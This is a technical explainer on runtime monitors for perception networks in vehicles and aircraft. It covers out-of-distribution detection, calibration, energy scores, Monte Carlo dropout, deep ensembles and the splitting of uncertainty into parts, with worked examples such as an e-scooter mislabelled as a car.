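# Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimates for Perception Networks at Runtime

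## What a perception network outputs and what a runtime monitor adds

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Given a camera image of a street, it might produce a list of rectangles, each labelled as a car, pedestrian or bicycle. Engineers use such networks in cars, drones and experimental landing systems for aircraft because nobody has managed to write rules by hand that pick out a pedestrian from raw pixels. Other software then acts on the description. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses the running example of an automated emergency brake, which decides whether to brake based on the positions, bounding boxes and motion of nearby road users. A missed or mislabelled object can therefore cause an accident.

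A runtime monitor checks the network in operation and accepts or rejects each output. Runtime monitoring is also called introspection or integrity monitoring, according to *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar-based detectors.

Machine-learning researchers came to this subject through novelty detection, the problem of recognising an input unlike any seen before. They now usually call it out-of-distribution detection, a term that dates from 2016 according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Safety engineers started from fault tolerance, which assumes that components will fail and adds mechanisms to contain the damage, and from runtime verification, which checks a running system against a formally stated property. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine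 Learning* that the two communities worked largely apart.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) illustrates the problem with a scooter that a network classifies as a car. Suppose the scooter is in the lane ahead, and the network's only classes are car, pedestrian and bicycle.

### From pixels to a labelled box

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (Apurv, Tian and Sherony, 2021) uses image crops of 160 by 160 pixels, or 76,800 numbers each.

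A network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and passes new ones on, so a network f with L layers computes

f(x) = f_L( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

for an input x. A layer consists of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(a) = max(0, a). A ReLU neuron with a negative sum outputs zero and counts as off; one with a positive sum passes the sum on and counts as on. In layers close to the output, on and off roughly track the presence or absence of some higher-level feature of the image, though seldom one that a person could name.

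The network that Apurv and colleagues used reduces the 76,800 pixel values to a 5 by 5 grid with 1,280 values at each position. A pooling step then merges the positions into a single list of 1,280 numbers. Such a list, the values of one inner layer for a given input, is called a feature vector. It is the network's compressed version of the image and the last layer's only input.

The last layer turns the feature vector into one raw number per class. These numbers are the logits. For the scooter, let them be 5 for car, 2 for pedestrian and 1 for bicycle. Softmax converts them into shares that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

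share of class i = exp(z_i) / ( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C) )

where C is the number of classes. The three exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the shares are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The network outputs "car" with a confidence of 93.6%.

Softmax cannot output "none of these", because the shares must sum to one over the classes on the list, and scooter is not on the list. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so values of −5, −8 and −9 would give the same 93.6%, although all of them are low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small changes in a logit have large effects because the exponential grows so fast. If the logit for car rises from 5 to 6, its confidence rises from 93.6% to 97.6%, and the combined probability of the other classes falls by more than half.

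A classifier only names what is in an image, while a detector also locates objects with bounding boxes, which are rectangles given by four numbers, such as the two centre coordinates, width and height. Each box has its own confidence. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this confidence in YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, as the product of the probability that the box contains an object, the probability of the class given that it does, and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Developers know the true box during training but not on the road, where the network's confidence is only an estimate of this product.

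Current detectors produce many boxes at once. The detector in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) outputs up to 300 detections per image, with six numbers for each. An alternative output stage yields 8,400 candidates and needs non-maximum suppression to discard duplicate boxes around the same object. Some detectors do not use softmax. In the version of YOLO26 that accepts free-text class names, a sigmoid function maps each logit separately to the range from 0 to 1, so the confidences need not sum to one. A scooter could then get a low confidence for every class, although this is not guaranteed.

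Before deployment, someone also has to choose a confidence cutoff, and the system drops every box that scores below it. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) gives 0.5 as an example. The scooter's box has the wrong label, but the system keeps it because its confidence is 93.6%.

### Training, testing and the missing answer

The weights come from training on labelled examples, which are images for which people have supplied the right answer. The *MicroVision* dataset (Rasch and Pai, 2026), for example, has 8,706 street images from Gothenburg with 34,866 boxes, which a model proposed and three annotators corrected. On 258 images that all three labelled independently, matching boxes had an average intersection over union of 0.887, so even human labels are slightly imprecise about where an object's edges are.

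In training, an algorithm runs an image through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how poorly the output matches the label. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. Apurv and colleagues used a loss of −log(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. This loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. Because it keeps falling as p approaches one, training keeps raising the network's confidence on the training images long after the network classifies them correctly.

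Developers hold back part of the data as a test set to measure how well the network does on images it was not trained on. Rasch and Pai held back 10% and split their data by scene, so that nearly identical frames of the same cyclist could not end up in both the training and test sets. Apurv and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,497 image crops from a separate day of driving, and it got 229 of them wrong, about 9%. This error rate holds only for images like those in the test set, and because it is an average, it cannot be used to tell which individual classifications are wrong.

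E-scooters illustrate the first limit, because if a network has no class for an object, any label it assigns will be wrong. Rasch and Pai report that many traffic datasets leave out e-scooters entirely, while others label their riders as "person". Apurv and colleagues found that a detector trained on the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, labelled e-scooter riders as persons.

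In operation, there are no labels to show when the network is wrong. Traditional safety monitors rarely had this problem. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. Both distances are available, and the rule is simple. No comparable instrument detects whether the object ahead is a car, and if one existed, the vehicle could use it instead of the network. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, conclude that a perception monitor has to rely on indirect evidence.

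The obvious indirect evidence is the network's confidence. The scooter's 93.6% implies a 6.4% risk of error if the network is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the actual share of correct outputs. For example, about 80% of all outputs with 80% confidence would be right. Softmax only ensures that the scores are positive and sum to 1, and developers can find out whether they match real frequencies only by counting errors on labelled data.

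In tests, a network's confidence has often been a poor match for its accuracy. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It got about 5% of the test images wrong, and its average confidence on those was 80%. They also fed random noise to a network for handwritten digits, which classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan ran a digit classifier on 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it classified around 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence of 95% or more.

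These are small networks, and newer ones can behave differently. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several recent image classifiers are more accurate on familiar images than their stated confidence implies. As the images became less familiar, though, confidence rose relative to accuracy in both old and new networks. The same stated confidence of 93.6% can therefore correspond to different accuracies on a clear day and in fog. The calibration of object detectors also often breaks down when the surroundings change, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new domains.

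Confidence is still useful. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. Confidence therefore ranked answers decently, even though it was a bad estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. A monitor can do a lot with a ranking because it only needs a number that tends to be higher for wrong outputs than for right ones, not the exact chance of an error.

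### Where a monitor looks and what happens next

A monitor can take its evidence from the network's input, inner layers or output. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) classify monitors this way in their survey, *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, which covers only those that sit outside the network and leave it unchanged. A team can add such a monitor to a finished network without retraining it.

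A monitor at the input compares each image with the training images. Ferreira and colleagues judge this good for detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but weak at detecting new kinds of object. A sharp, well-lit image of an unfamiliar object such as a scooter looks much like other street scenes and would probably pass. The monitor also uses no information about the particular network, so it cannot identify which ordinary images that network gets wrong.

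The network's inner layers provide more information. The scooter's feature vector may lie far from those of the cars in the training set. Its activation pattern, meaning which neurons in a layer are on and which are off, may also be one that no training car produced. The monitor in the 2018 example detects the scooter by its activation pattern. Choosing what to monitor is difficult because a network has many layers, each with hundreds or thousands of values, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed rule for which layer or comparison suits which task.

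The output is the easiest thing to monitor, because it already contains labels, boxes and confidences. But a monitor that relies on confidence fails when the confidence is misleading, as with the scooter's 93.6%. Missed objects are even harder to catch, because a detector that misses the scooter may produce no box, and so no confidence to check. Some designs add another sensor for this reason. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can confirm that something solid is in the lane, but it is much less useful for telling a car from a scooter.

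The monitor reduces its evidence, whatever the source, to a score, a single number that is higher when the output is less trustworthy. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm triggers a fallback, a way of controlling the vehicle that does not depend on the rejected output.

The simplest score is one minus the confidence, which is 0.064 for the scooter. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor accepts the label "car". With a threshold of 0.05, it rejects the label, but it also rejects every correct output with a confidence below 95%, so the vehicle may spend much of its time in fallback. A second monitor might instead use the distance between an object's feature vector and that of the nearest training car. If this distance is almost always below 10 for correctly labelled cars and is 19 for the scooter, a threshold of 12 rejects the scooter and accepts nearly all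 the real cars. Most of the work in building a monitor is finding a score that separates right from wrong outputs this cleanly, though on real data the two groups overlap.

There is less research on the fallback. Ferreira and colleagues observe that most studies cover the alarm but not what the vehicle should do after it. The vehicle might switch to a simpler controller (the Simplex architecture), hand control to a human driver, or brake. However, a driver may need longer to react than the situation allows, and a sudden stop on a motorway is itself a hazard. Whatever the fallback, time is short. At ten images a second, the rate in an example from the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, the monitor has a new output to judge every tenth of a second, and a car at 72 kilometres an hour travels two metres in that time.

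## Deciding which failures the monitor must catch

A monitor that catches one kind of failure can be useless against another. A rule that switches off a landing system in fog won't help with a scooter on a sunny street, or when a network mislabels an ordinary car in perfect weather. A team must therefore decide which failures matter before it chooses a score. Dario and colleagues sort the inputs that can cause failures into three groups, which they call threats, and match each with its own type of monitor.

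### Threats and the monitors they call for

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system. The term comes from automotive safety, and EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has adopted it for machine learning. Dario and colleagues work with an experimental system that finds the runway in a camera image during landing, and they define its ODD by four conditions:

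- The runway has distinctive markings.
- The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. Among other things, this puts it between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and at most 4 degrees to either side.
- The whole runway is visible in the image.
- The landing takes place in clear daylight, without fog or rain.

An input from outside these conditions is an ODD violation, and an ODD monitor catches it by checking rules. Satellite positioning supplies the aircraft's position and inertial sensors supply its attitude, so the monitor can compare both with the limits of the cone without using the image. Engineers can verify such rules, and a regulator can certify them. However, the monitor covers only conditions that someone has written down and a sensor can measure. The runway images had no weather records, so the ODD monitor in the experiment checked only the cone limits.

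In this scheme, an OOD input lies inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. One example is a landing in clear daylight at a desert airport, when the network was trained on runways surrounded by grass. An OOD monitor compares the new image with the training images. Dario and colleagues' monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and it raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme relative to the training set.

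An in-distribution error is a wrong output on an input that resembles the training data. Because the image itself is not unusual, the monitor has to examine the network's inner layers or output. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring. They put most published "OOD detectors" in this category because those methods use the network's features or confidence. An unusual feature vector can come from an unusual image or from the network's error on an ordinary one, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

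Training data does not always match the ODD. Only about 64% of the 12,212 images in the runway training set fell within the approach cone, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training.

### Changed appearance and new kinds of object

OOD inputs can differ from the training data in appearance or in content. Under covariate shift, familiar kinds of objects look different, as when a detector trained on summer streets is used in snow or a faulty camera adds noise. Under semantic shift, a new kind of object appears, such as the scooter. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images with no class for dogs.

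Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define both formally. Let x be an image, y its correct label, and P_train and P_test the distributions in training and in later use. Covariate shift means that

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x)

so the mix of images changes, but any given image keeps the same correct label. Semantic shift means that the new labels do not occur in the training set at all, so P_train(y) = 0 for each of them.

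Papers use these terms differently. Ferreira and colleagues call new classes "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for unusual members of known classes, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the network was trained on summer data. Under the definitions above, both examples are covariate shift, because "truck" and "pedestrian" are still the right labels.

A network may label a snow-covered car correctly, but it can never correctly label a scooter if it has no class for scooters, so the two cases need different remedies. If an image is noisy, a vehicle can filter the noise or use a backup sensor. Ferreira and colleagues warn that the response to an alarm about a new kind of object should not depend on getting a better estimate of the label.

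Existing detectors respond more readily to changes in appearance than to new kinds of object, even though new kinds of object guarantee an error. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues collected 31,807 images from 637 classes that are absent from ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The new images look much like those in ImageNet-1K because both sets came from the same larger collection. On the new images, recent detectors did little better than plain softmax confidence. The same detectors reacted strongly to harmless changes. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the network's answer, but it worsened the image's rank by almost 40% under two of the detectors. A monitor that uses such a detector might raise an alarm when the light changes but miss a new kind of object, such as a scooter, on a clear day.

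### Model scope

Whether an input is unfamiliar and whether the network gets it wrong are separate questions. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the distinction precise with the idea of model scope. For a network f, and with y(x) as the true answer for input x, the model scope is

D_f = { x : f(x) = y(x) }

that is, the set of inputs on which the network is correct. An ideal monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects every other. An ideal OOD detector instead accepts every input from the training distribution and rejects every other. The training distribution depends only on how people collected the data, whereas the model scope belongs to one particular network and changes when a team retrains it.

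Computing the model scope requires the true answers, which are not available in operation. It is easy to check on labelled test data, given a rule for what counts as correct. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues count the network as wrong on an image if it misses the runway or adds a box that matches no runway.

Some in-distribution inputs are outside the model scope, and some OOD inputs are inside it because networks generalise. Guérin and colleagues brightened the small CIFAR-10 photographs in steps. At one brightness level, the network's accuracy dropped by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. A detector that rejected all of these images would discard at least four correct answers for every wrong one.

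Other inputs resemble the training data but still fall outside the model scope, such as the test images that the e-scooter classifier of Apurv and colleagues got wrong. Networks even misclassify some of the images they trained on. An OOD detector that works as intended accepts all of these inputs.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating a perfect OOD detector. They knew which dataset each image came from, so they could fill in the detector's decisions from the labels. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (images of house numbers) as in-distribution datasets and paired each with nine OOD datasets: three with new classes, three with blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Testing these 27 pairings with two network architectures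 gave 54 test cases.

They then measured recall, the share of the network's errors that the perfect detector caught. For new classes, the median recall over 18 cases was below 0.93, so the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of them. Recall was even lower for the altered images and the attacks. Precision, the share of rejected inputs on which the network was wrong, was always 1 for new classes and much lower for the other two groups.

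A short calculation explains the pattern. Let q be the share of inputs that are OOD, e_o the network's error rate on them, and e_f its error rate on familiar inputs. A perfect OOD detector catches every error on OOD inputs and none on familiar ones, so

recall = q·e_o / ( q·e_o + (1 − q)·e_f ) and precision = e_o

The network gets every input from a new class wrong, so e_o is 1 and precision is 100%. With equal numbers of OOD and familiar inputs and a 5% error rate on familiar ones, recall is 95%. If the OOD inputs are only blurred and the network gets 20% of them wrong, recall falls to 80% and precision to 20%.

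Recall also depends on q, and unfamiliar objects are much rarer on the road than in these tests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs show a new kind of object and the network gets 5% of the other 9,900 wrong, which is 495 errors. The perfect detector catches 100 of the 595 errors, or 17%. If the network failed on only 0.1% of familiar inputs, it would make about ten such errors, and the detector would catch 91% of the total. The value of OOD detection therefore depends on how often unfamiliar inputs appear compared with how often the network fails on familiar ones. The figures from Guérin and colleagues come from small images and will not apply to a vehicle, but a team can estimate both rates for its own system.

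The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors on the same 54 cases. One, Outside-the-Box, encloses the training feature vectors in boxes and rejects whatever falls outside. It had the highest recall for the network's errors but not for OOD inputs.

### Why "out-of-distribution" has no sharp boundary

It is often unclear whether an image is OOD. Brightness can increase in arbitrarily small steps, and no particular step takes an image out of the distribution, but the image may end up so washed out that people would disagree on whether it still shows a dog. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that images have so many pixel values that even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images, so a team cannot define familiar images as those that do. Strictly, only the training images are certain to be in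 the distribution.

Class names are also an unreliable guide to whether an input is OOD. Yang and colleagues point out that "frozen dessert" is a new label for a network trained on "ice cream", though many of the pictures would be the same. People can hardly tell a viola from a violin in a photograph without seeing them side by side. A network trained to separate dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a familiar animal with a changed appearance. Researchers also disagree about adversarial attacks, which Guérin and colleagues treat as OOD inputs and Dario and colleagues treat as a source of in-distribution errors.

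This vagueness has led to flawed test sets. *In or Out?* reports that more than half of the data in some OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K contained objects from the training classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "OOD" images included a class the network had trained on. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. A published detection rate can therefore depend as much on how the test set was assembled as on how well the detector works.

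### Is OOD detection the right target?

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, reach the same view from within the OOD field. Researchers had disagreed over whether a detector should reject inputs with a changed appearance. Averly and Chao note that rejecting them all makes sense only if the network misclassifies every one, and accepting them all only if it misclassifies none. They propose rejecting exactly the inputs that the deployed network misclassifies. In their tests, no single method was best across new classes, altered images and familiar images, and plain softmax confidence often beat newer methods at finding errors on known classes.

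In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a reasonable goal, but argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool for it. Training rewards such a network only for learning features that separate those classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and a common distance score reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

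Their objection to confidence is that it reflects doubt about which known class to choose, and a familiar image can cause such doubt. Many ImageNet photographs show several of the listed objects, and networks are less confident about them. An alarm on such a photograph is a mistake for an OOD detector, but it may be useful for a monitor meant to catch errors, since a network could easily get an ambiguous image wrong. This part of the argument therefore counts more against using confidence for OOD detection than against using it to warn of errors. The dogs are a problem for both uses, because the network must mislabel each one and the distance score barely changes.

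Larger networks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell familiar images from OOD ones using features of both, an advantage no real monitor would have. Even with the largest network they tried, its AUROC on images from *ImageNet-OOD* was still more than five points below perfect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) uses OOD images found inside ImageNet's own validation set. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, every supervised network and detector it tested also accepted most of the OOD images. *Decodable but Not Detectable* responds directly to Li and colleagues and extends their criticism, describing its own findings as complementary.

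There is still a good case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. A network cannot correctly classify an object whose class it lacks, so every correct alarm about a new kind of object also catches an error. For changes in appearance, rejection is a precaution. A test-set error rate does not carry over to very different images, so the safety case must treat even a correct answer on one of them as partly luck. Dario and colleagues accept the resulting false alarms because severe corruption is rare. In their runway experiment, the simple image-based monitor caught far more of the failures on badly corrupted images than the monitor that used the network's features.

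Some researchers combine the aims of catching errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define OOD by both the input distribution and the network. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best rule for rejecting inputs must trade off catching misclassified inputs against separating familiar from unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend keeping OOD inputs in the test data. It seems sensible to treat errors as the target and unfamiliarity as one clue to them, which is most useful where nobody has tested the network.

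### From hazards to monitors

To choose a monitor, safety engineers first list the vehicle's hazards using standard hazard analysis and state a plain-language objective for each, such as "the car must not hit a pedestrian". Then they translate each objective into something a monitor can check. Ferreira and colleagues use the example of an emergency brake to show why this is hard for perception. The brake should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot distinguish the two, and stopping for everything would make the car barely usable. The specific hazard to write down is therefore that the network labels a pedestrian as a vehicle.

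For each hazard, the team asks whether it arises outside the ODD. If it arises inside, the next question is whether the training data contain enough similar cases. If they do not, the threat is an OOD input, and the team notes whether the appearance or the kind of object is new. If they do, the threat is an in-distribution error. For an emergency brake designed for city streets in daylight, the result might look like this:

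| Hazard | Threat | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The car is driving at night | ODD violation | A rule based on the time of day or a light sensor |
| Low sun washes out the camera image | OOD input, covariate shift | A comparison of brightness and contrast with the training images |
| The network labels an e-scooter as a car | OOD input, semantic shift | A score from the feature vector or activation pattern |
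| The network labels an ordinary pedestrian as a vehicle | In-distribution error | A score from the network's output or inner layers, tested on known errors |

One hazard can need more than one row. A pedestrian in heavy rain may be a violation of the operational design domain (ODD) if the system is designed only for dry weather, or an out-of-distribution input if rain is allowed but rare in the training data. If no available monitor can detect a hazard, the team has to narrow the ODD, collect more training data or add a sensor.

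Dario and colleagues apply the ODD rules first and the image comparison second, since neither needs the network's output. The out-of-model-scope monitor then checks the network's output for the remaining inputs.

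## Estimating uncertainty from the network's own outputs

The error-detection scores that need the least computation use numbers the network already produces. More demanding methods run the network several times on the same image, train several copies of it, or replace its output layer. In 2026 comparisons, some of these methods did no better than a single ordinary network.

### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

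Researchers call the softmax confidence the maximum softmax probability, and one minus this value is their standard baseline score. It needs no extra storage and almost no computing time, but it ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Entropy takes all the shares into account:

H(p) = −( p_1 log₂ p_1 + … + p_C log₂ p_C )

The entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one class has a 100% share and 1 when two classes have 50% each. The scooter's shares of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% give 0.40 bits, and the maximum for three classes is 1.58 bits.

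Developers have to measure a network's calibration before treating its confidence as a probability. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort labelled test outputs into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its bin. Suppose one bin holds half the outputs, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and a second bin holds the other half, with 60% and 59%. The error is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 percentage points. The figure changes somewhat with the choice of bins.

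Temperature scaling corrects the confidence after training by dividing every logit by a single number T:

share of class i = exp(z_i / T) / ( exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_C / T) )

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images held back from training, and store it. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. At T = 2, the scooter's 93.6% becomes 73.6%. The predicted class stays the same, because dividing by T doesn't change the order of the logits.

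Temperature scaling helps a monitor mainly by making its threshold interpretable. A threshold of 0.3 then rejects outputs with less than about a 70% chance of being correct. With two classes, scaling doesn't otherwise help, because confidence depends only on the gap between the logits divided by T. Changing T changes every score but not their order, so a threshold adjusted to match rejects exactly the same outputs. With more classes, the order can change. The threshold keeps its meaning only for images like those used to choose T, so a T chosen in clear daylight can't be relied on in fog. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call temperature scaling a strong baseline but warn that a calibrated network can still be confidently wrong once conditions change.

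### The energy score

Because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, (10, 0) and (20, 10) both give a confidence of 99.995%. The energy score, which Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed for OOD detection in 2020, also reflects how high the logits are overall:

E(x) = −log( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C) )

With natural logarithms, the energy is −10 for the logits (10, 0) and −20 for (20, 10). Higher energy means a less trustworthy output. The monitor needs access to the logits, but it stores nothing else and runs the network only once.

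The score works when an unfamiliar image activates the learned features only weakly, so that all the logits are low. The scooter's logits of 5, 2 and 1 give an energy of −5.1. If correctly labelled cars almost always have an energy below −8, a threshold of −8 rejects the scooter despite its confidence of 93.6%. Logits of −5, −8 and −9 give the same confidence but an energy of +4.9, which is even further above the threshold.

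The energy score relies on familiar images having high logits, but the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities and doesn't enforce this. Familiar images often do have high logits, but a team has to check this on its own network. Energy is also poor at detecting ties. Logits of (10, 10) favor neither class, yet their energy is −10.7, slightly lower than the −10.0 for (10, 0). Energy is therefore better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, and confidence or entropy to detecting ambiguous ones.

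### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

One might expect confidence to fall steadily as an input moves away from the training data. In a ReLU network the opposite can happen. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, the whole network is just a linear function, so its logits have the form

z(x) = Vx + a

for a fixed matrix V and vector a. Now multiply the input x by a growing factor α. Beyond some point no more neurons switch, and the logits become αVx + a. Unless two classes have the same slope in that direction, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows in proportion to α, and the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

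A classifier can become more confident as an input moves further from its training data. For example, a network might take one number, x, and for positive x output a logit of 2x for "car" and x for "pedestrian". Its confidence in "car" is 73% at x = 1, 99.3% at x = 5 and 99.995% at x = 10, even if every training example had an x below 1. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input is scaled up in almost any direction.

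Temperature scaling cannot prevent this overconfidence, because dividing a growing gap by a fixed T still leaves a growing gap. Energy fails in the same example, since it falls towards −2x as x grows. The proof shows that nothing in the network's design makes confidence fall with distance. It does not show that every strange photograph gets a high confidence, because it concerns inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded. Remedies include distance-aware output layers and treating the last layer's weights as uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the latter measurably reduces the overconfidence.

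### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the neurons at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout, introduced in 2016, keeps the random switching on in operation. The monitor runs the same image through the network M times, with different neurons off each time, and averages the outputs:

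p̄ = ( p_1 + … + p_M ) / M

where each p_m is a full list of class shares. The score is the entropy of p̄ or the variance of the individual outputs. The vehicle stores only one network but runs it M times per image. If only the last layer uses dropout, the monitor can compute the earlier layers once, but this keeps only part of the benefit.

The dropout rate affects both how well the network learns and how much its outputs vary in operation, so the rate that gives the best accuracy may give the wrong amount of variation. The M versions also share one set of weights and tend to make the same mistakes, and their outputs often agree on inputs far from the training data when they should differ.

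A deep ensemble consists of M networks that developers train separately from different random starting weights. The monitor averages their outputs in the same way. The networks learn different solutions that agree on the training images but can disagree elsewhere, so disagreement between them is a useful sign of an unfamiliar input. An ensemble needs M times the training, memory and computation of a single network. Ensembles commonly have five members, and the gains from adding more are smaller.

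Several ensemble designs reduce the number of stored weights by sharing them between members. BatchEnsemble stores one set of weights and a small adjustment for each member, but Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that its members behave almost identically. A sub-ensemble shares the early layers and trains several copies of the last layers.

Even a full ensemble cannot detect a mistake that all its members make. The members learn from the same images and choose from the same classes, so they may all label a scooter a car with high confidence.

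### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

An average of 50% for each of two classes can arise in different ways. The members may each give 50:50, or they may be confident of opposite answers. The standard formula separates these cases by comparing the entropy of the average with the average of the entropies:

H(p̄) = ( H(p_1) + … + H(p_M) ) / M + epistemic part

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members' predictions is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which measures how much the members disagree, is the epistemic part. The results for an ensemble of two networks with two output classes are as follows.

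| Outputs of the two members | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the top row, the members' average output is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's output has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits measure their disagreement. In the middle row, both members' outputs indicate that the image is ambiguous. The bottom row shows almost no uncertainty of either kind, and its values would be the same if both members were wrong.

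The size of each part also depends on the formula. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variance instead of entropy. For one class, the total is p̄(1 − p̄), the aleatoric part is the average of p_m(1 − p_m), and the epistemic part is the variance of the p_m. For the top row, this gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, so the epistemic share is 64%, compared with 53% using entropy.

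There is good reason to doubt that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty works as the names suggest. If it did, high epistemic uncertainty would mean a team should collect more training data, and high aleatoric uncertainty would point to a need for a better sensor. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none that gave two separate estimates in practice. *Position* (2025) cites a deep ensemble on ImageNet whose epistemic and aleatoric estimates were almost perfectly correlated. It also reports that aleatoric estimates detected OOD inputs about as well as epistemic ones, which should be better at this task.

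*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose one of two ensemble members outputs (1, 0) and the other (0.9, 0.1). The total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, of which 0.23 is aleatoric and only 0.05 epistemic, although the only doubt comes from the members' disagreement. No other pair of outputs with the same total has a larger epistemic part. With M members, this limit matters for images whose aleatoric part is at most 1/M bits, or 0.2 bits for an ensemble of five. The paper proves the exact boundary for two classes and conjectures it for more.

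Larger networks are usually more confident, so more of their outputs fall in this range. In experiments with networks of 4 to 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest networks. Adding ensemble members raised it again. An epistemic score can therefore fall when a team installs a larger network, even if the training data are just as sparse.

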